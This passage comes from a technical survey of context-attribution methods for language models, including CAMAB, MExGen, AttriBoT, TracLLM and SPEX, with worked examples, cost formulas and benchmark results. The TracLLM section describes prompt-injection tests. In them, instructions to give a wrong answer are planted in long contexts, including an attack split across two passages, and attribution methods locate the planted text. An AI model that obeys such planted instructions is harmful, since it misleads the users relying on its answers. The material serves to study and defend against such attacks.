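
ContextCite draws all its random deletions before the first pass. Even if the first 20 passes over the bridge article point to one sentence, each of the 100 sentences still has a 50% chance of being deleted in each of the other 44 passes. CAMAB (Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit) chooses each deletion based on the scores so far, aiming to find the influential sources in fewer passes. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* and later published a heavily revised version in the Findings of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference.

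### Bandits and Thompson sampling

In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler has a limited number of pulls to spend on several slot machines with unknown payout rates. Always playing the machine with the best record risks missing a better one, while playing all of them equally wastes pulls on bad ones. William R. Thompson proposed a compromise in 1933. The gambler keeps a probability distribution for each machine's payout rate, draws one random value from each distribution, and plays the machine with the highest draw. A machine with few pulls has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes the highest, and the gambler tries it again.

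In context attribution, each source corresponds to a slot machine, but one pass plays many machines at once and returns a single score for the set. CAMAB therefore uses the linear form of Thompson sampling from Shipra Agrawal and Navin Goyal's *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (2012), which models the payoff as a weighted sum of features plus noise. Here the features record which sources are present.

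The gambling analogy is imperfect because a gambler keeps the winnings from each play, while in attribution only the final estimates matter. Thompson sampling favours sets with high scores, even though a pass that makes the response improbable can be as informative as one that keeps it likely.

### Two rounds by hand

The score y of a pass is the response's log-probability f(S) divided by the number of tokens in the response. CAMAB assumes that y equals a constant w₀, plus a weight for each source present, plus noise. It starts from a belief in which every weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and it sets the noise variance σ² to 0.01. Each round has four steps:

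1. Draw one random set of weights from the current belief.
2. Keep every source whose drawn weight is positive and remove the others.
3. Run one scoring pass on what remains.
4. Update the belief with the new score.

If xₜ is the ablation vector of round t with an extra 1 in front for the constant, the update is

$$P_t = P_{t-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2} x_t x_t^{\top}, \qquad h_t = h_{t-1} + \frac{y_t}{\sigma^2} x_t, \qquad \mu_t = P_t^{-1} h_t.$$

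The new belief is a normal distribution with mean μₜ and covariance Pₜ⁻¹. At the start, P₀ is the identity matrix and h₀ is zero. After the last round, the means are the attribution scores.

Suppose there are three sources, and only A contains the answer. The average log-probability per token is −0.1 with A and −2.1 without it. In round 1 the drawn weights are 0.8 for A, 0.5 for B and −0.6 for C, so A and B stay and the score is −0.1. One pass can't separate the effects of the constant, A and B, so the update divides the score equally among them, and each gets a mean of −0.03. Log-probabilities are never positive, so even a good first score makes the sources that were kept look slightly harmful.

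In round 2 the draws are −0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. B and C stay, and the score falls to −2.1.

| | Constant | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean after round 1 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Mean after round 2 | −0.44 | 0.77 | −0.44 | −1.21 |
| Chance of staying in round 3 | – | 89% | 29% | 3% |

Two passes are enough to rank A first. But CAMAB now wrongly attributes most of the low score to C, because C was present in the bad round and absent in the good one. A pass with B alone would correct this. It would score −2.1 again, which would show that C made no difference and that A is worth 2. CAMAB can run that pass only if A's sampled weight is negative, which has only an 11% chance of happening in round 3.

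The final means equal the weights from a ridge regression on all the passes, which minimises the squared error plus 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights. CAMAB therefore does not assume, as LASSO does, that few sources matter, so any saving in passes has to come from choosing better sets.

The main change from the first version was to fit all the weights together. The first version, from Pan and colleagues in June 2025, kept a separate estimate for each source and credited every source in a set with the set's whole score. An irrelevant sentence could therefore score nearly as high as the important one if the two often appeared in the same sets. That version also kept a fixed share of the sources in each round. It rescaled scores so that the empty context got 0 and the full context got 1, and clipped anything outside that range.

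### What the weights measure

After the first few rounds, CAMAB no longer selects sets as if by tossing a coin for each source, so its weights no longer estimate the Banzhaf value. They reflect the model's behaviour on the sets the algorithm selected most often, which can differ between runs with different random draws.

Copies make this worse. Once one of the three sentences that give the bridge's opening year has a high weight, almost every later set contains it, so the other two make no difference to the score. CAMAB could easily rank one copy first and the others among the irrelevant sentences, whereas random half-ablations give all three the same credit on average.

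Pan and colleagues argue that the matrix P implicitly captures interactions. In their example, a question with 11 sentences, the weights of two sentences about the same plant genus had a correlation of 0.18 after 200 rounds. The formula gives little support for this argument, because scores enter h but never P. P records which sources appeared together, regardless of what the model did with them, and scores affect it only through the choice of later sets. In the worked example, the correlation of −0.5 between A and B after round 1 would be the same for any score. For the same reason, the variances in P⁻¹ are a poor guide to how far one can trust the weights. They depend on the assumed noise of 0.01 and will be too small if the model is far from linear.

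How well CAMAB works on long texts is uncertain. Each pass returns one number, so m passes can determine at most m combinations of the n + 1 weights. Forty passes are nearly enough to determine the weights for 42 sentences. With 1,000 sentences, the weights would keep at least 96% of their initial variance on average after forty passes, and CAMAB would still keep or delete most sources almost at random. A very influential sentence might still stand out, but CAMAB has no equivalent of the k log n result for LASSO.

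### Results at 20 to 100 queries

Pan and colleagues tested CAMAB with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, CNN/DailyMail and TyDi QA. They give the sample size as 10,000 examples per dataset in the main text but 1,000 in the appendix. The main budgets were 20, 40 and 60 queries, where a query is one inference pass. The table shows the log-probability drop per token for Llama at 40 queries. SHAP here means Kernel SHAP.

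| Dataset and number of sources removed | CAMAB | SHAP | ContextCite | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, top 1 | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.429 | 0.024 |
| HotpotQA, top 5 | 0.717 | 0.648 | 0.632 | 0.103 |
| CNN/DailyMail, top 1 | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.358 | 0.073 |
| CNN/DailyMail, top 5 | 1.129 | 1.041 | 1.025 | 0.389 |
| TyDi QA, top 1 | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.429 | 0.069 |
| TyDi QA, top 5 | 0.893 | 0.872 | 0.631 | 0.373 |

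A drop of 0.521 means the typical probability of a response token fell by about 40%. On CNN/DailyMail, CAMAB and SHAP were within 1% of each other for the top one and top three sentences, though CAMAB led by 8% for the top five. Pan and colleagues attribute the near-tie to the structure of news articles, which put their main facts at the beginning and end, where any reasonable method finds them quickly. On Qwen, however, CAMAB's drops on CNN/DailyMail were 7% to 12% larger than SHAP's.

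CAMAB's advantage is clearest at very small budgets. For HotpotQA on Llama, the drops were:

| | 20 queries | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMAB, top 1 | 0.501 | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| SHAP, top 1 | 0.265 | 0.475 | 0.509 | 0.520 |
| CAMAB, top 5 | 0.647 | 0.717 | 0.733 | 0.730 |
| SHAP, top 5 | 0.414 | 0.648 | 0.710 | 0.747 |

CAMAB reached 95% of its final top-1 drop with 20 queries. SHAP had nearly caught up by 60 queries, and at 100 it was ahead for the top three and top five. CAMAB stopped improving after 60, as one would expect from a method that settles on a few strong sources and seldom tests the rest. Pan and colleagues warn that it can get stuck on a suboptimal answer. They recommend it for tight budgets and say that SHAP or ContextCite may do better when the budget allows many passes.

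Another test used 200 HotpotQA questions for which annotators had marked the supporting sentences. With 40 queries, CAMAB's top-scoring sentence was among those marked 78% of the time, against 68% for SHAP and 5.5% for random scores. Average precision was 0.688 for CAMAB and 0.598 for SHAP. The test did not include ContextCite, and it measures agreement with the annotators, though a model may not have used the sentences they marked.

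These comparisons also leave out exact LOO, which would have been practical for most of them. On a typical HotpotQA example, LOO takes about 43 passes, only three more than CAMAB at 40 queries, and no method can beat LOO on the top-1 drop. The 200 questions with marked evidence had at most 40 sentences each, and on CNN/DailyMail LOO needs only about 33 passes, fewer than the budget. CAMAB does process fewer tokens, because its sets kept about 17 sentences on average in one HotpotQA test, while LOO keeps all but one. Only on TyDi QA, where the articles are much longer, does LOO need far more passes than these budgets allow. CAMAB did well there with 20 queries, but its top-1 drop at 40 was no larger than SHAP's.

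### Why SHAP beat ContextCite here

Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found the opposite order, with ContextCite ahead of Kernel SHAP, especially when there were few ablations. Pan and colleagues also measured BERTScore on HotpotQA, and some of those results agree with this. BERTScore here is the similarity between the original answer and a new one written without the top sources, so a lower score is better. On Llama with 20 queries, ContextCite did better than SHAP whether one, three or five sentences were removed (0.605 against 0.668 for one). At 40 queries, SHAP was ahead on Llama (0.562 against 0.601 for one sentence), but ContextCite kept a slight lead on Qwen (0.490 against 0.504).

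ContextCite hardly improved with more queries. Its BERTScore, where lower is better, went from 0.605 at 20 queries to 0.598 at 60, while SHAP's fell from 0.668 to 0.527. Pan and colleagues suggest that LASSO needs more samples to select the right sources, but something other than the number of samples seems to have limited ContextCite here. In the *TokenShapley* tests, by contrast, it improved a great deal between 8 and 64 ablations.

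The reward is one possible explanation. CAMAB and SHAP fitted the average log-probability, the same quantity that the log-probability drop measures, while ContextCite fitted its usual logit. The logit and the log-probability diverge for near-certain answers, so a regression on logits can use its few nonzero weights to fit differences that barely affect the log-probability drop.

Pan and colleagues queried the models through commercial services for CAMAB and SHAP, but ran ContextCite on their own server because its official code reads the model's full logits. The method doesn't require the full logits, since the logit it uses can be computed from the probability of the response. Differences in numerical precision or prompt format between the two systems could have changed the results.

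Cohen-Wang and colleagues also attributed each sentence of a response separately and used LASSO for both estimators, whereas Pan and colleagues attributed the whole response and don't mention a sparsity penalty for SHAP. The reward and the separate server seem more likely causes, because they differed between ContextCite and its rivals only in the later tests. Rerunning both estimators on the same server with the same reward would show whether they are. Until then, CAMAB's lead over SHAP is better established than its lead over ContextCite.

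### Fewer passes, but one after another

CAMAB can't start a query until the previous one has finished. ContextCite, SHAP and LOO set all their deletions in advance, so they can run their queries at the same time. On 100 HotpotQA examples with 100 queries each, CAMAB took 33.9 seconds per example, less than SHAP's 36.9 because CAMAB's sets contained fewer tokens. SHAP's time works out to about a third of a second per query, so its queries evidently ran mostly in sequence too. With enough hardware to run them all together, SHAP could have finished in little more than the time of one query, while CAMAB would still need about 13 seconds for 40 queries.

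The delay matters to a user waiting for an explanation, but much less in an audit of thousands of stored responses, where a server can run one pass for each of many responses at once. A compromise would be to draw eight sets from the same belief, run them together and then update the belief, which turns 40 passes into five rounds. Each set would then rely on slightly older information. Pan and colleagues did not test this.

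### Scores from generated text alone

CAMAB needs the probability of a fixed response, which many commercial services no longer provide. Even a service that returns the most likely tokens at each position may not be enough, because a deletion can make the original words so improbable that they drop off the list, as Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. Their method, MExGen, can work without probabilities. It generates a new answer for each ablated input and scores that answer by comparing it with the original.

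The comparison can use the two texts' embedding similarity or BERTScore. A second model can also make the comparison by estimating either how probable the original answer is given the new one or whether the original implies the new one. MExGen then computes LOO scores, a linear fit called C-LIME, or a local form of Shapley values that deletes only neighbouring units together.

C-LIME removes at most three units at a time and uses five to ten ablations per unit, so 100 sentences take 500 to 1,000 runs. If the model's probabilities aren't available, each run has to generate an answer. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel measured 18 GPU-seconds per answer on HotpotQA. At that rate, ten ablations for each of 41 sentences would take about two GPU-hours.

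To limit the number of runs, MExGen works from coarse to fine. For example, it might score 20 paragraphs, split the two highest-scoring ones into five sentences each, and then score the resulting 28 units. With ten ablations per unit, this takes 480 runs instead of 1,000. MExGen is also a form of adaptive search, but it uses earlier results to choose what to score only once per level, so all the runs within a level can go in parallel. At the first level, it may miss a fact that appears in several paragraphs, because deleting one of them changes little. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used MExGen this way on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, scoring sentences first and then the words of the top sentence, though with log-probabilities.

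Scores from text alone are a rough substitute for scores from log-probabilities. In the published version of their paper (2025), Monteiro Paes and colleagues found rank correlations between the two of 0.43 to 0.58, depending on the task and similarity measure. BERTScore came closest to the log-probability scores in their summarisation test. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought the BERTScore version explained a summary better and 35% chose the log-probability version. The participants could not check what had influenced the model, so the survey measures only how convincing the explanations looked.

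When only text is available, asking the model to rank the sources itself takes far less computation, since it needs just one generating run. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this by removing the top-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. For DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/DailyMail, the model's own ranking scored 13.5, the same as MExGen's LOO version and close to C-LIME's 14.1. On XSum, another set of news summaries, the gap was wider, at 10.5 against 12.7. The smaller Granite-3.3-8B ranked its sources much less well, scoring 7.1 on CNN/DailyMail against 17.3 for C-LIME with log-probabilities. For a large model and a tight budget, any text-only method ought to beat the model's own ranking.

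## Cheaper leave-one-out scores (AttriBoT and TracLLM)

AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out (LOO) scores with a small fraction of the computation that exact scores take. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel designed it for large models reading long texts, where exact LOO can take far more computation than generating the response. It combines four techniques: reusing work from earlier passes, testing groups of sources before single ones, substituting a small model for the large one, and using the small model to discard sources before the large one scores the rest. Unlike ContextCite and CAMAB, it doesn't fit a regression.

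### Four ways to save computation

In the compute formulas below, P is the number of parameters in the large model, P′ is the number in the small model, and T is the number of tokens per source. The large model takes about 2P operations to process a token, so exact LOO takes about 2PTn(n − 1) operations. The formulas leave out the question and the response, which are usually short.

Caching saves about half of this computation without changing the scores. A transformer processes text from left to right. At each layer it computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens use when they attend to it. These vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the model can store them during its first pass over the bridge article. For the pass without sentence 60, it reuses the stored vectors for sentences 1 to 59 and processes only sentences 61 to 100, the question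 and the response. It can't reuse the vectors for the later sentences, because those contain information from sentence 60. The saving therefore grows with the position of the deleted sentence, from nothing for the first to nearly everything for the last.

Caching saves little computation for ContextCite. Each ablation randomly removes about half the sentences, so on average only one sentence comes before the first gap, and the model must compute new vectors for everything after it.

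AttriBoT's second technique is a form of the coarse-to-fine search that MExGen also uses. Suppose the bridge article has ten paragraphs of ten sentences. The model first runs ten passes, each leaving out one paragraph and processing the other 90 sentences. AttriBoT keeps the two paragraphs with the highest scores, joins them into a 20-sentence text, and computes LOO scores within it, which takes 20 passes over 19 sentences each. The model processes 900 + 380 = 1,280 sentences in total, about 7.7 times fewer than the 9,900 for exact LOO. In the general formula, H is the number of sources per group and β is the fraction of groups that AttriBoT keeps.

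The third technique replaces the large model with a smaller one from the same family, called a proxy. The proxy only scores the response the large model wrote, so it works well if deleting a source changes that response's probability to a similar degree in both models. An 8-billion-parameter (8B) proxy does 8/70 of the computation of a 70B model, an 8.75-fold saving.

The fourth device, pruning, uses the proxy only to discard sources. The 8B model scores all 100 sentences, AttriBoT keeps the top ten, and the 70B model computes LOO scores within those ten. The 8B model's passes take as much compute as 1,131 sentence readings by the 70B model. Rescoring adds 10 × 9 = 90 readings, or only 8% more, which brings the total to 1,221, an 8.1-fold reduction. In the formula, α is the fraction of sources kept.

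| Device | Operations | Saving in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact LOO | 2PTn(n − 1) | 1 |
| Cached keys and values | PTn(n − 1) | 2 |
| Groups before members | 2PTn[(β² + 1/H)n − β − 1] | 7.7 |
| Small model alone | 2P′Tn(n − 1) | 8.75 |
| Small model prunes, large model rescores | 2PTn[(α² + P′/P)n − α − P′/P] | 8.1 |

The reductions in compute multiply when the techniques apply to different parts of the computation. Caching, grouping and an 8B proxy together give a reduction of 2 × 7.7 × 8.75, or about 135-fold. The true figure is nearer 114, because the formulas leave out the first full pass, which is normally already done when the response is generated. A proxy did not generate the response, so it has to run that pass itself, plus another over the shortened text.

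With groups of a fixed size H, AttriBoT can't reduce computation by much more than a factor of H, and the computation still grows with the square of n. Larger groups therefore help with longer texts. If AttriBoT keeps g groups, the model processes roughly n²/H + g²H² sentences, which is smallest when H³ = n²/(2g²). For two groups, the best size is about 11 sentences in a text of 100 and 50 in a text of 1,000. The longer text then takes 20 passes over 950 sentences and 100 passes over 99. At 30 tokens a sentence, that is 867,000 tokens, compared with 30 million for exact LOO and 1.44 million for the 96 ablations that ContextCite would need under its sparsity assumption. With the group size chosen this way, the number of tokens grows roughly as n^(4/3), provided that everything relevant still lies in two groups.

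### How much accuracy the savings cost

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel approximated the LOO scores of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The proxies came from the same families and were as small as 1 billion parameters for Llama and 0.5 billion for Qwen. The researchers tested about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 (questions about Wikipedia articles, which they cut to ten paragraphs) and QASPER (questions about research papers). The sources were sentences in the first two datasets and paragraphs in QASPER, averaging 38 to 50 per question.

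On HotpotQA, the 8B model's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the 70B model's, and even the 1B model's reached 0.88. Scoring groups first depends on a paragraph's score tracking the sum of its sentences' LOO scores, and the correlation between the two was 0.97. These correlations may overstate the agreement, because most sentences score near zero and a few large scores can dominate. A more direct test is to count how many of the important sources survive pruning. When the 8B model kept ten of about 41 sentences, the ten included 85% of those with outlying scores under the 70B model. The other 15% were pruned before the 70B model could rescore them. Keeping ten of 100, as in the example above, would prune a larger share.

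Caching made attribution 1.6 times faster in practice, instead of the theoretical 2, probably in part because every pass still has to process the question and the response. Combinations of techniques made it more than 300 times faster. At that speed, attribution took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the response, or roughly 0.6 GPU-seconds for a HotpotQA question. Most of this speedup must have come from the small models, because the groups in these datasets contained only three to five sources on average, which limits how much grouping can help.

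AttriBoT measures the loss of accuracy in two ways. Against HotpotQA's human labels of which sentences support the answer, average precision fell by 10% when compute was cut 300-fold. Agreement with the large model's own LOO scores, which AttriBoT was built to approximate, fell further. Smaller proxies and harsher pruning both reduced this agreement even more.

With Llama as the target, some version of AttriBoT came closer to exact LOO than ContextCite, attention weights, gradients or text embeddings at nearly every level of computation. With Qwen, attention weights did unusually well for how little computation they need, and no version of AttriBoT beat them there. For questions that depend on a small part of the text, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel suggest caching in all cases and keeping three to five paragraphs or sentences. They also recommend combining proxies with groups, because the combined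 error isn't simply the sum of the two separate errors.

The predicted savings are largest with hundreds of sources, but none of the tests had that many. AttriBoT also has no bound on its error. Liaw and colleagues address this gap by working out how many calls are enough to approximate all LOO scores at once.

### Copies in different groups

Scoring groups first works badly when the same fact appears in several of them. If the three bridge sentences that give the opening year are in three different groups, every group scores 0 in the idealised case, and AttriBoT's choice of two groups out of ten is arbitrary. There are three possible outcomes:

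- In 47% of cases, one copy survives. It is now the only source of the year, so it gets the full score, although its exact LOO score is 0.
- In another 47%, no copy survives. The remaining text no longer supports the answer, and the scores within it are meaningless.
- In the other 7%, two copies survive and both score 0.

In the first case, AttriBoT gives a more useful answer than exact LOO, but only by luck, and the difference would count as an error in a comparison with exact LOO. When the copies are within one paragraph, the paragraph gets a high score and is kept, but each sentence in it then scores 0. The correlation of 0.97 suggests that this was rare in HotpotQA, where each question comes with short passages from different Wikipedia pages.

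Copies in long documents tend to be far apart. Of the 59 facts with copies that Yuan and colleagues selected from long PDF files for their masking tests, 56 had a copy on another page. Retrieval can bring the copies together. For half of the questions whose evidence had a copy on another page, a standard keyword search ranked both the annotated page and a page with a copy in its top five.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel strongly recommend removing duplicates before computing LOO scores. This is easy when passages are identical but hard when a sentence restates a chart. Yuan and colleagues tried to find such copies automatically. A model wrote down the fact in a given region, searched for other regions with the same key words or numbers, and checked whether each of them established the fact by itself. By an initial count, the method found only about half of the pages with copies, but masking everything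 it found still had a much larger effect than masking one region. Across three models, 76% to 86% of correct answers remained correct when only the annotated region was masked, compared with 32% to 38% when all the detected copies were masked and 20% to 24% when every annotated copy was masked. Grouping sources by the fact they state, instead of by their position, might let LOO detect repeated evidence, though the search for copies would require extra model calls.

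### When a small model is a poor stand-in

A proxy's scores are useful only if the proxy relies on the same sources as the large model. The two could differ when the large model can produce a fact from its training but the small one needs it in the context. The proxy would then give a high score to a sentence that the large model did not need. The proxy could also give low scores to sources that the large model did need, if the answer requires combining several sources in a way that the small model can't. The response would then be improbable for the proxy whatever the text contained, and deleting a source would barely change that probability.

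The high correlations on HotpotQA, whose questions often require two facts, suggest that such differences were not common there. But the tests covered only questions that came with supporting text, so they are weak evidence about long summaries or complicated reasoning. The proxy's training also affects accuracy. When Liu, Kandpal and Raffel used Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 7B as a proxy for Llama 70B, the scores were somewhat less accurate than with proxies from the Llama family.

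This matters for commercial models, where a user who can't get log-probabilities may have to use an open model from another developer. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which traces outputs through attention weights, suggests Llama-3.1-8B as a stand-in when the response came from a model such as GPT-5. If the large model can score a fixed response, deleting the top-ranked sources together is again a check that takes little compute, and here it can also show that the proxy missed a source.

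### Repeated splitting in TracLLM

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) extends the coarse-to-fine search to many levels and can use Shapley values in place of LOO scores. It was designed to investigate attacks in which someone plants text in a long context to control a model's output. The user sets K, the number of sources to find. TracLLM halves the text repeatedly until it has more than K groups, scores them, keeps the K highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and scores again.

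With K = 5 and 1,000 sources, TracLLM first scores eight groups of 125. It keeps five and splits them into ten groups of 62 or 63, keeps five of those, and continues until each group is a single source, which takes eight rounds. Doubling the number of sources adds only one round.

In each round, TracLLM estimates the groups' Shapley values by adding the groups in random orders, 20 by default. A round with ten groups then takes 200 passes. With e orders, the total number of passes grows as K·e·log n, whereas the same procedure on single sources takes e·n passes. Token use grows as K·e·T·n instead of e·T·n².

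The table compares the methods for sources of 30 tokens. AttriBoT's row covers only its grouping of sentences, with 10 per group in the shorter text and 50 in the longer. TracLLM's row counts only its Shapley search.

| | Passes, 100 sources | Passes, 1,000 sources | Tokens, 100 sources | Tokens, 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact LOO | 100 | 1,000 | 297,000 | 30 million |
| AttriBoT, groups only | 30 | 120 | 38,400 | 867,000 |
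| Shapley, 20 orders | 2,000 | 20,000 | 3.0 million | 300 million |
| TracLLM, 20 orders | 960 | 1,560 | 660,000 | 6.8 million |

TracLLM therefore requires less computation than Shapley values, but it requires less than exact LOO only in longer texts. For 100 sources, it processes more than twice as many tokens as LOO. Wang, Zou and colleagues found that ordinary Shapley sampling took 18 times as long as TracLLM on a 40,000-word text split into 100-word passages, which matches the ratio predicted from the token counts.

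One of TracLLM's two adjustments to Shapley values is to average only the largest 20% of each group's contributions across the different orders. If an answer needs two sentences together, each then gets full credit instead of the half that the Shapley value gives it. On Natural Questions with five planted documents, this change raised precision and recall from 0.78 to 0.90.

TracLLM also runs the search with two other scoring methods, LOO and the single-source score (the probability of the response when a source is the only context), and gives each source the highest of its three scores. A high score therefore means that the source can have a large effect in some context, which is useful to know about a suspicious passage. It does not show how much the source contributed on average, and the scores do not add up to the total effect.

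Wang, Zou and colleagues proved that the search with exact Shapley values finds every relevant source in two situations, as long as K is at least the number of relevant sources. The first is when the model gives the output only if all of these sources are present, and the second is when any one of them is enough. In both situations, groups that contain a relevant source have positive Shapley values and all other groups have a value of 0, so the K highest-scoring groups include every group that contains a relevant source.

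The proof does not cover mixtures of the two. Suppose source C is enough by itself, and so are A and B together. If B and C are in the same group, that group produces the answer without A, so the group containing A scores 0 and TracLLM may discard it. In practice, TracLLM also estimates the values from a limited number of random orders, so they are not exact.

### Tests with planted text

In the main tests, Wang, Zou and colleagues split long documents, such as sets of Wikipedia paragraphs from the question dataset MuSiQue, into 100-word passages. They inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five random places. They then gave the result to Llama 3.1 8B and used each attribution method to select the five passages most responsible for the wrong answer. The table shows the share of selected passages that contained inserted text. It also shows the score each method would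 give one of five copies in an idealised case where any one copy is enough to produce the full effect, which is worth 1.

| Method | Score of one copy in theory | Precision, MuSiQue | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 0 | 0.17 | 192 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 1/16 | 0.72 | 411 |
| Shapley, 5 orders | 1/5 | 0.68 | 456 |
| Single-source score | 1 | 0.94 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 1 | 0.94 | 404 |

The theoretical scores explain most of the ranking. ContextCite's score is low because a copy matters only when the other four are missing, which happens in one in 16 random half-ablations. TracLLM gives each copy full credit because it averages only the orders in which that copy comes first, about a fifth of the total. The small number of orders limited Shapley's precision. Using 20 orders raised it to 0.95 but increased the time to 1,876 seconds.

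The single-source score did as well as TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time. It needs one very short pass per source, and the test suited it because each planted instruction could produce the wrong answer alone. It did worse when one instruction had to be found instead of five, identifying an average of 84% of the planted passages across three datasets, compared with 93% for TracLLM.

The gap was much wider when an attack needed two passages together. For example, one planted passage gave Bob's favourite phrase as "No idea." and another told the model to answer with Bob's favourite phrase. With GPT-4o-mini, TracLLM found 95% of such passages, compared with 14% for the single-source score. The researchers had no log-probabilities for this model, so they compared newly generated answers with the original using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences.

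TracLLM also worked on a real error. Google's AI search summaries once recommended glue to keep cheese on pizza, apparently because of a joke on Reddit. Given the output and 303 comments from the discussion, TracLLM identified the joke as the most influential comment.

If an attacker plants more than K passages, a user can remove the K passages that TracLLM identifies, check whether the output changes, and run TracLLM again if it does not. With ten planted instructions and K = 5, this took 2.11 runs on average and found 80% of the affected passages.

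TracLLM takes about seven minutes per response on MuSiQue, so it is better suited to investigating an attack afterward than to routine use. A newer method, AttnTrace, has largely overtaken it. Three of AttnTrace's four creators had also worked on TracLLM. Wang, Geng and colleagues report that AttnTrace takes around 10 seconds per response, while TracLLM takes more than 100. On HotpotQA, AttnTrace had a precision and recall of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM.

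### How the target decides the ranking

AttriBoT's tests use exact LOO scores as the correct answer, but exact LOO is the worst of the five methods in the table above. An error-free version of AttriBoT would have had a precision of 0.17 on MuSiQue, because it would have reproduced LOO's failure on repeated sources. The tests also put ContextCite at a disadvantage, because it gives repeated sources some credit and a comparison with LOO counts that credit as an error.

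The finding that AttriBoT matches ContextCite's accuracy with far less compute therefore applies only to approximating LOO. Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged ContextCite by removing several sources together and by random ablations, so their results can't be combined with this one into a single ranking.

Trinh and colleagues ran all three methods on the same models and data, which shows how much depends on the measure. These are their results for Qwen3-8B on TyDi QA, where higher is better in every column:

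| | Top-1 drop | Top-5 drop | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 61.7 | 120.0 | 0.96 |
| AttriBoT | 99.8 | 146.4 | 0.94 |
| TracLLM | 50.2 | 147.3 | 0.76 |

Each method comes first on one measure. AttriBoT does best when the test removes one source, as LOO does, and ContextCite does best when the test removes random sets of sources, as ContextCite's own ablations do. TracLLM leads on the top-5 drop, but by too little to mean much. Trinh and colleagues also tested whether a model could still answer multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity with only the top-ranked sources, or without them. TracLLM had the best combined score for the two conditions in seven of nine settings.

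The results also depend on the model. On Llama 3 8B, ContextCite had a top-1 drop of 64.2 on TyDi QA, while AttriBoT had only 38.9. No method can beat exact LOO on this measure, so the gap presumably comes from AttriBoT's approximations rather than its target. Comparing each method's scores with exact values of its target, on texts short enough to compute them, would separate approximation error from error due to the choice of target.

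## Finding sources that act together (SPEX and ProxySPEX)

ContextCite, CAMAB and AttriBoT give each source a single score. Adding these scores predicts the effect of removing several sources only if those sources act independently. SPEX and its successor ProxySPEX also estimate scores for combinations of sources, so their results can show that two sentences produced an answer together, or that either one was enough. Estimating these extra scores takes many more passes, from under a thousand to about 43,000 per response in the published experiments.

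### What a linear surrogate misses

Take again the answer that needs two sentences, one naming the bridge's architect and one giving the architect's birthplace. The value is 1 if both stay and 0 otherwise. In random half-ablations, four cases are equally likely:

| Sentences that stay | True value | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| Architect only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Birthplace only | 0 | 0.25 |
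| Both | 1 | 0.75 |

The best linear fit gives each sentence a weight of 0.5, because the value averages 0.5 with that sentence and 0 without it. Every prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 1/16. The value has a variance of 3/16, so the linear fit explains two-thirds of that variance.

The missing third belongs to the pair. Let xᵢ be −1 if source i stays and +1 if it goes. Any function of the ablation is then a sum with one term for each combination T of sources:

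$$f = \sum_{T \subseteq N} F(T) \prod_{i \in T} x_i.$$

This is the Fourier expansion of f, and the numbers F(T) are its coefficients. For the architect sentence A and the birthplace sentence B, it is

$$f = \tfrac14 - \tfrac14 x_A - \tfrac14 x_B + \tfrac14 x_A x_B.$$

If A and B were copies, and either one was enough, it would be

$$f = \tfrac34 - \tfrac14 x_A - \tfrac14 x_B - \tfrac14 x_A x_B.$$

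The single terms are the same in both formulas. A source's Banzhaf value is −2 times its single coefficient, so partners and copies have the same Banzhaf values. The pair term distinguishes them because it is positive for partners and negative for copies.

Over all ablations, the terms are uncorrelated and each product has a variance of 1. The variance of f is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant. If an answer needs all of k sources, each of their 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty combinations has a coefficient of size 1/2ᵏ. Only k of these combinations are single sources, so the share of the variance that a linear fit explains is

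$$\frac{k}{2^k - 1}.$$

This share is 67% for two sources, 43% for three, 27% for four and 16% for five. The shares are the same for k copies, because only the signs of the coefficients change.

A poor fit doesn't necessarily mean a wrong ranking. When an answer needs five sentences, each still gets a weight of 1/16, and irrelevant sentences get 0. But all five are present in only 1 in 32 half-ablations, or about two of ContextCite's 64. With 64 ablations, a weight of 1/16 is roughly 1.6 standard errors, while the largest accidental effect among 100 sentences is about 3 standard errors. Separating the five from the rest would take more than 200 ablations. When the answer needs only two sentences, 64 are enough, because the weights are about eight standard errors. Interactions may also make rankings less stable in practice. Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on documents with copied facts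 and found that its ranking of text blocks was only moderately stable between 64 and 128 ablations.

### Too many combinations to list

One hundred sentences form 4,950 pairs and about 79 million combinations of up to five. With 1,000 sentences, there are more than 8 trillion.

The main obstacle to searching every combination is that the regression has to store and search a column for each candidate. This becomes impossible well before the number of passes becomes too large. Under LASSO's k log n rule, going from 100 single sentences to 79 million combinations raises the logarithm from 4.6 to 18, so the same number of nonzero terms requires only about four times as many passes. Earlier methods for measuring interactions mostly stopped at about 20 sources.

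Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, looked for the important combinations without listing the others. They used the Möbius transform, in which a term counts only when every source in it is present:

$$f(S) = \sum_{R \subseteq S} I(R).$$

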